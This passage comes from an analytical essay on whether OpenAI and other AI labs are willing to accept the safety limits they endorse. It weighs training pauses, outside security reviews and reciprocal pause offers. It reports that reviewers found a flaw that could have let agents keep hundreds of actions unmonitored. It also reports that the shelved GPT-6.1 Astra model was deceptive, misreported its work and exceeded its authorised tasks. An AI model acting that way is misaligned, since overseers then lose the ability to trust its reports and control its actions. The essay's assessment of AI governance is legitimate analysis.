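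OpenAI's decision to let outsiders examine its systems may be better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than the pauses. On 22 October two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported flaws they had found in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI risked embarrassment by letting the reviewers in, and the findings did cause some. A company unwilling to accept limits might have taken that risk to get expert help with its security, but it would have been less likely to let the reviewers publish their findings. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. By late October the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI had been training its most advanced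 models again for three weeks.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a larger sacrifice, because the company announced it just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched a rival model. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had been more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as speaking of a "trade-off" and saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

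But a model that lies about its work is also a bad product. Businesses would have been reluctant to trust it with their files, and OpenAI would have had to answer for any damage it caused. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for further training, so it didn't lose everything it had spent.

OpenAI gave up only the extra sales that a better flagship model would have brought in over two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October it had planned the launch. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and the improved GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November at prices 20% lower, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

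In November, about two months after Altman had agreed on the need for a slower pace, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale. OpenAI rated it as its first publicly released model to reach "High" on its own measure of self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* ("OpenAI announces 'GPT-6.2 Astra', a capable worker strong in spreadsheets and slides"). A company that would slow down only with its rivals might well have released the model, but so would one that didn't want to slow down at all.

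The August pause, the September pause and the shelved release should count as closer to one piece of evidence than three, because all of them followed a single run of security failures, under pressure from the same courts and politicians. Suppose each had a likelihood ratio of 1.3, and an analyst began with a 30% estimate that OpenAI is willing to accept the limits it endorses. Three independent episodes would raise that estimate to about 48%, but the right figure is closer to 36%, which is what one episode would justify alone.

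### "Only if others do"

Company leaders mostly explain their conduct by citing what their competitors are doing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. In effect, they claim they would accept limits if their competitors were bound too. Fast development neither supports nor refutes this claim, just as a state's arms buildup doesn't show whether it would accept mutual limits.

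Other conduct could test the claim.

| What a company might do | Would a willing company do it? | Would an unwilling company do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a voluntary accord | Yes | Yes |
| Support a law whose requirements it already meets | Yes | Often, especially if its rivals don't meet them |
| Support a law that would delay its own next model | Often | Rarely |
| Offer to pause for a set time if named rivals do the same under outside inspection | Often | Only if it expected them to refuse |
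| Stay paused after finishing its own repairs, because a rival has also paused | Sometimes | Almost never |

Events in the summer of 2026 nearly tested the last row. OpenAI held back its largest run until 28 August, and Anthropic paused some of its own training for several weeks after incidents it had reported in late July. For part of that time, at least two leading companies were probably not "blazing ahead". But Anthropic's pause became public only around the beginning of September, after OpenAI had restarted, so OpenAI may not have known there was a pause to match. OpenAI also announced its own two-week pause only after it had ended. A company that wanted others to join its pause would announce it on the first day and say what would persuade it to continue.

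OpenAI made no such offer in its announcement of 18 August or in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. In *Path to Astra*, it said it was willing to slow down when its protections were not sufficient. That condition concerns OpenAI's own safeguards, and OpenAI can satisfy it without any rival slowing down.

Companies may have a legal reason not to make reciprocal offers, since competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking US antitrust law. But a willing company could ask the government for an exemption, or for a law that imposed the same pause on all companies.

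The timing of an offer also affects how convincing it is. A company that has just released the best model would benefit from a freeze that kept its rivals behind, and one that has fallen behind would benefit from a pause that let it catch up. An offer is most convincing when the company would lose an advantage, for example if it proposed a pause when it was about to overtake its rivals.

Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators goes further than a promise to act only if others do, because Anthropic made it before anyone had agreed to match it. Its value as evidence will depend on the terms. An unwilling company could tolerate evaluators who saw only what it chose to show them and needed its permission to publish, but it would have more to fear from evaluators who could look wherever they liked and report a broken promise to the public.

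It also matters which rivals a company means. Thorbecke notes that American companies often cite China as the reason they can't slow down, although the strongest pressure seems to come from one another. If she is right, an American law that bound all of them would remove most of that pressure, and a willing company should support it. A company that instead demanded that China join first would set a much harder condition to meet. Only five of China's ten leading model developers published any safety test results with a release over the past year, according to a report by the research group Concordia AI, which Thorbecke cites. An unwilling American company could therefore easily keep saying that the condition had not been met.
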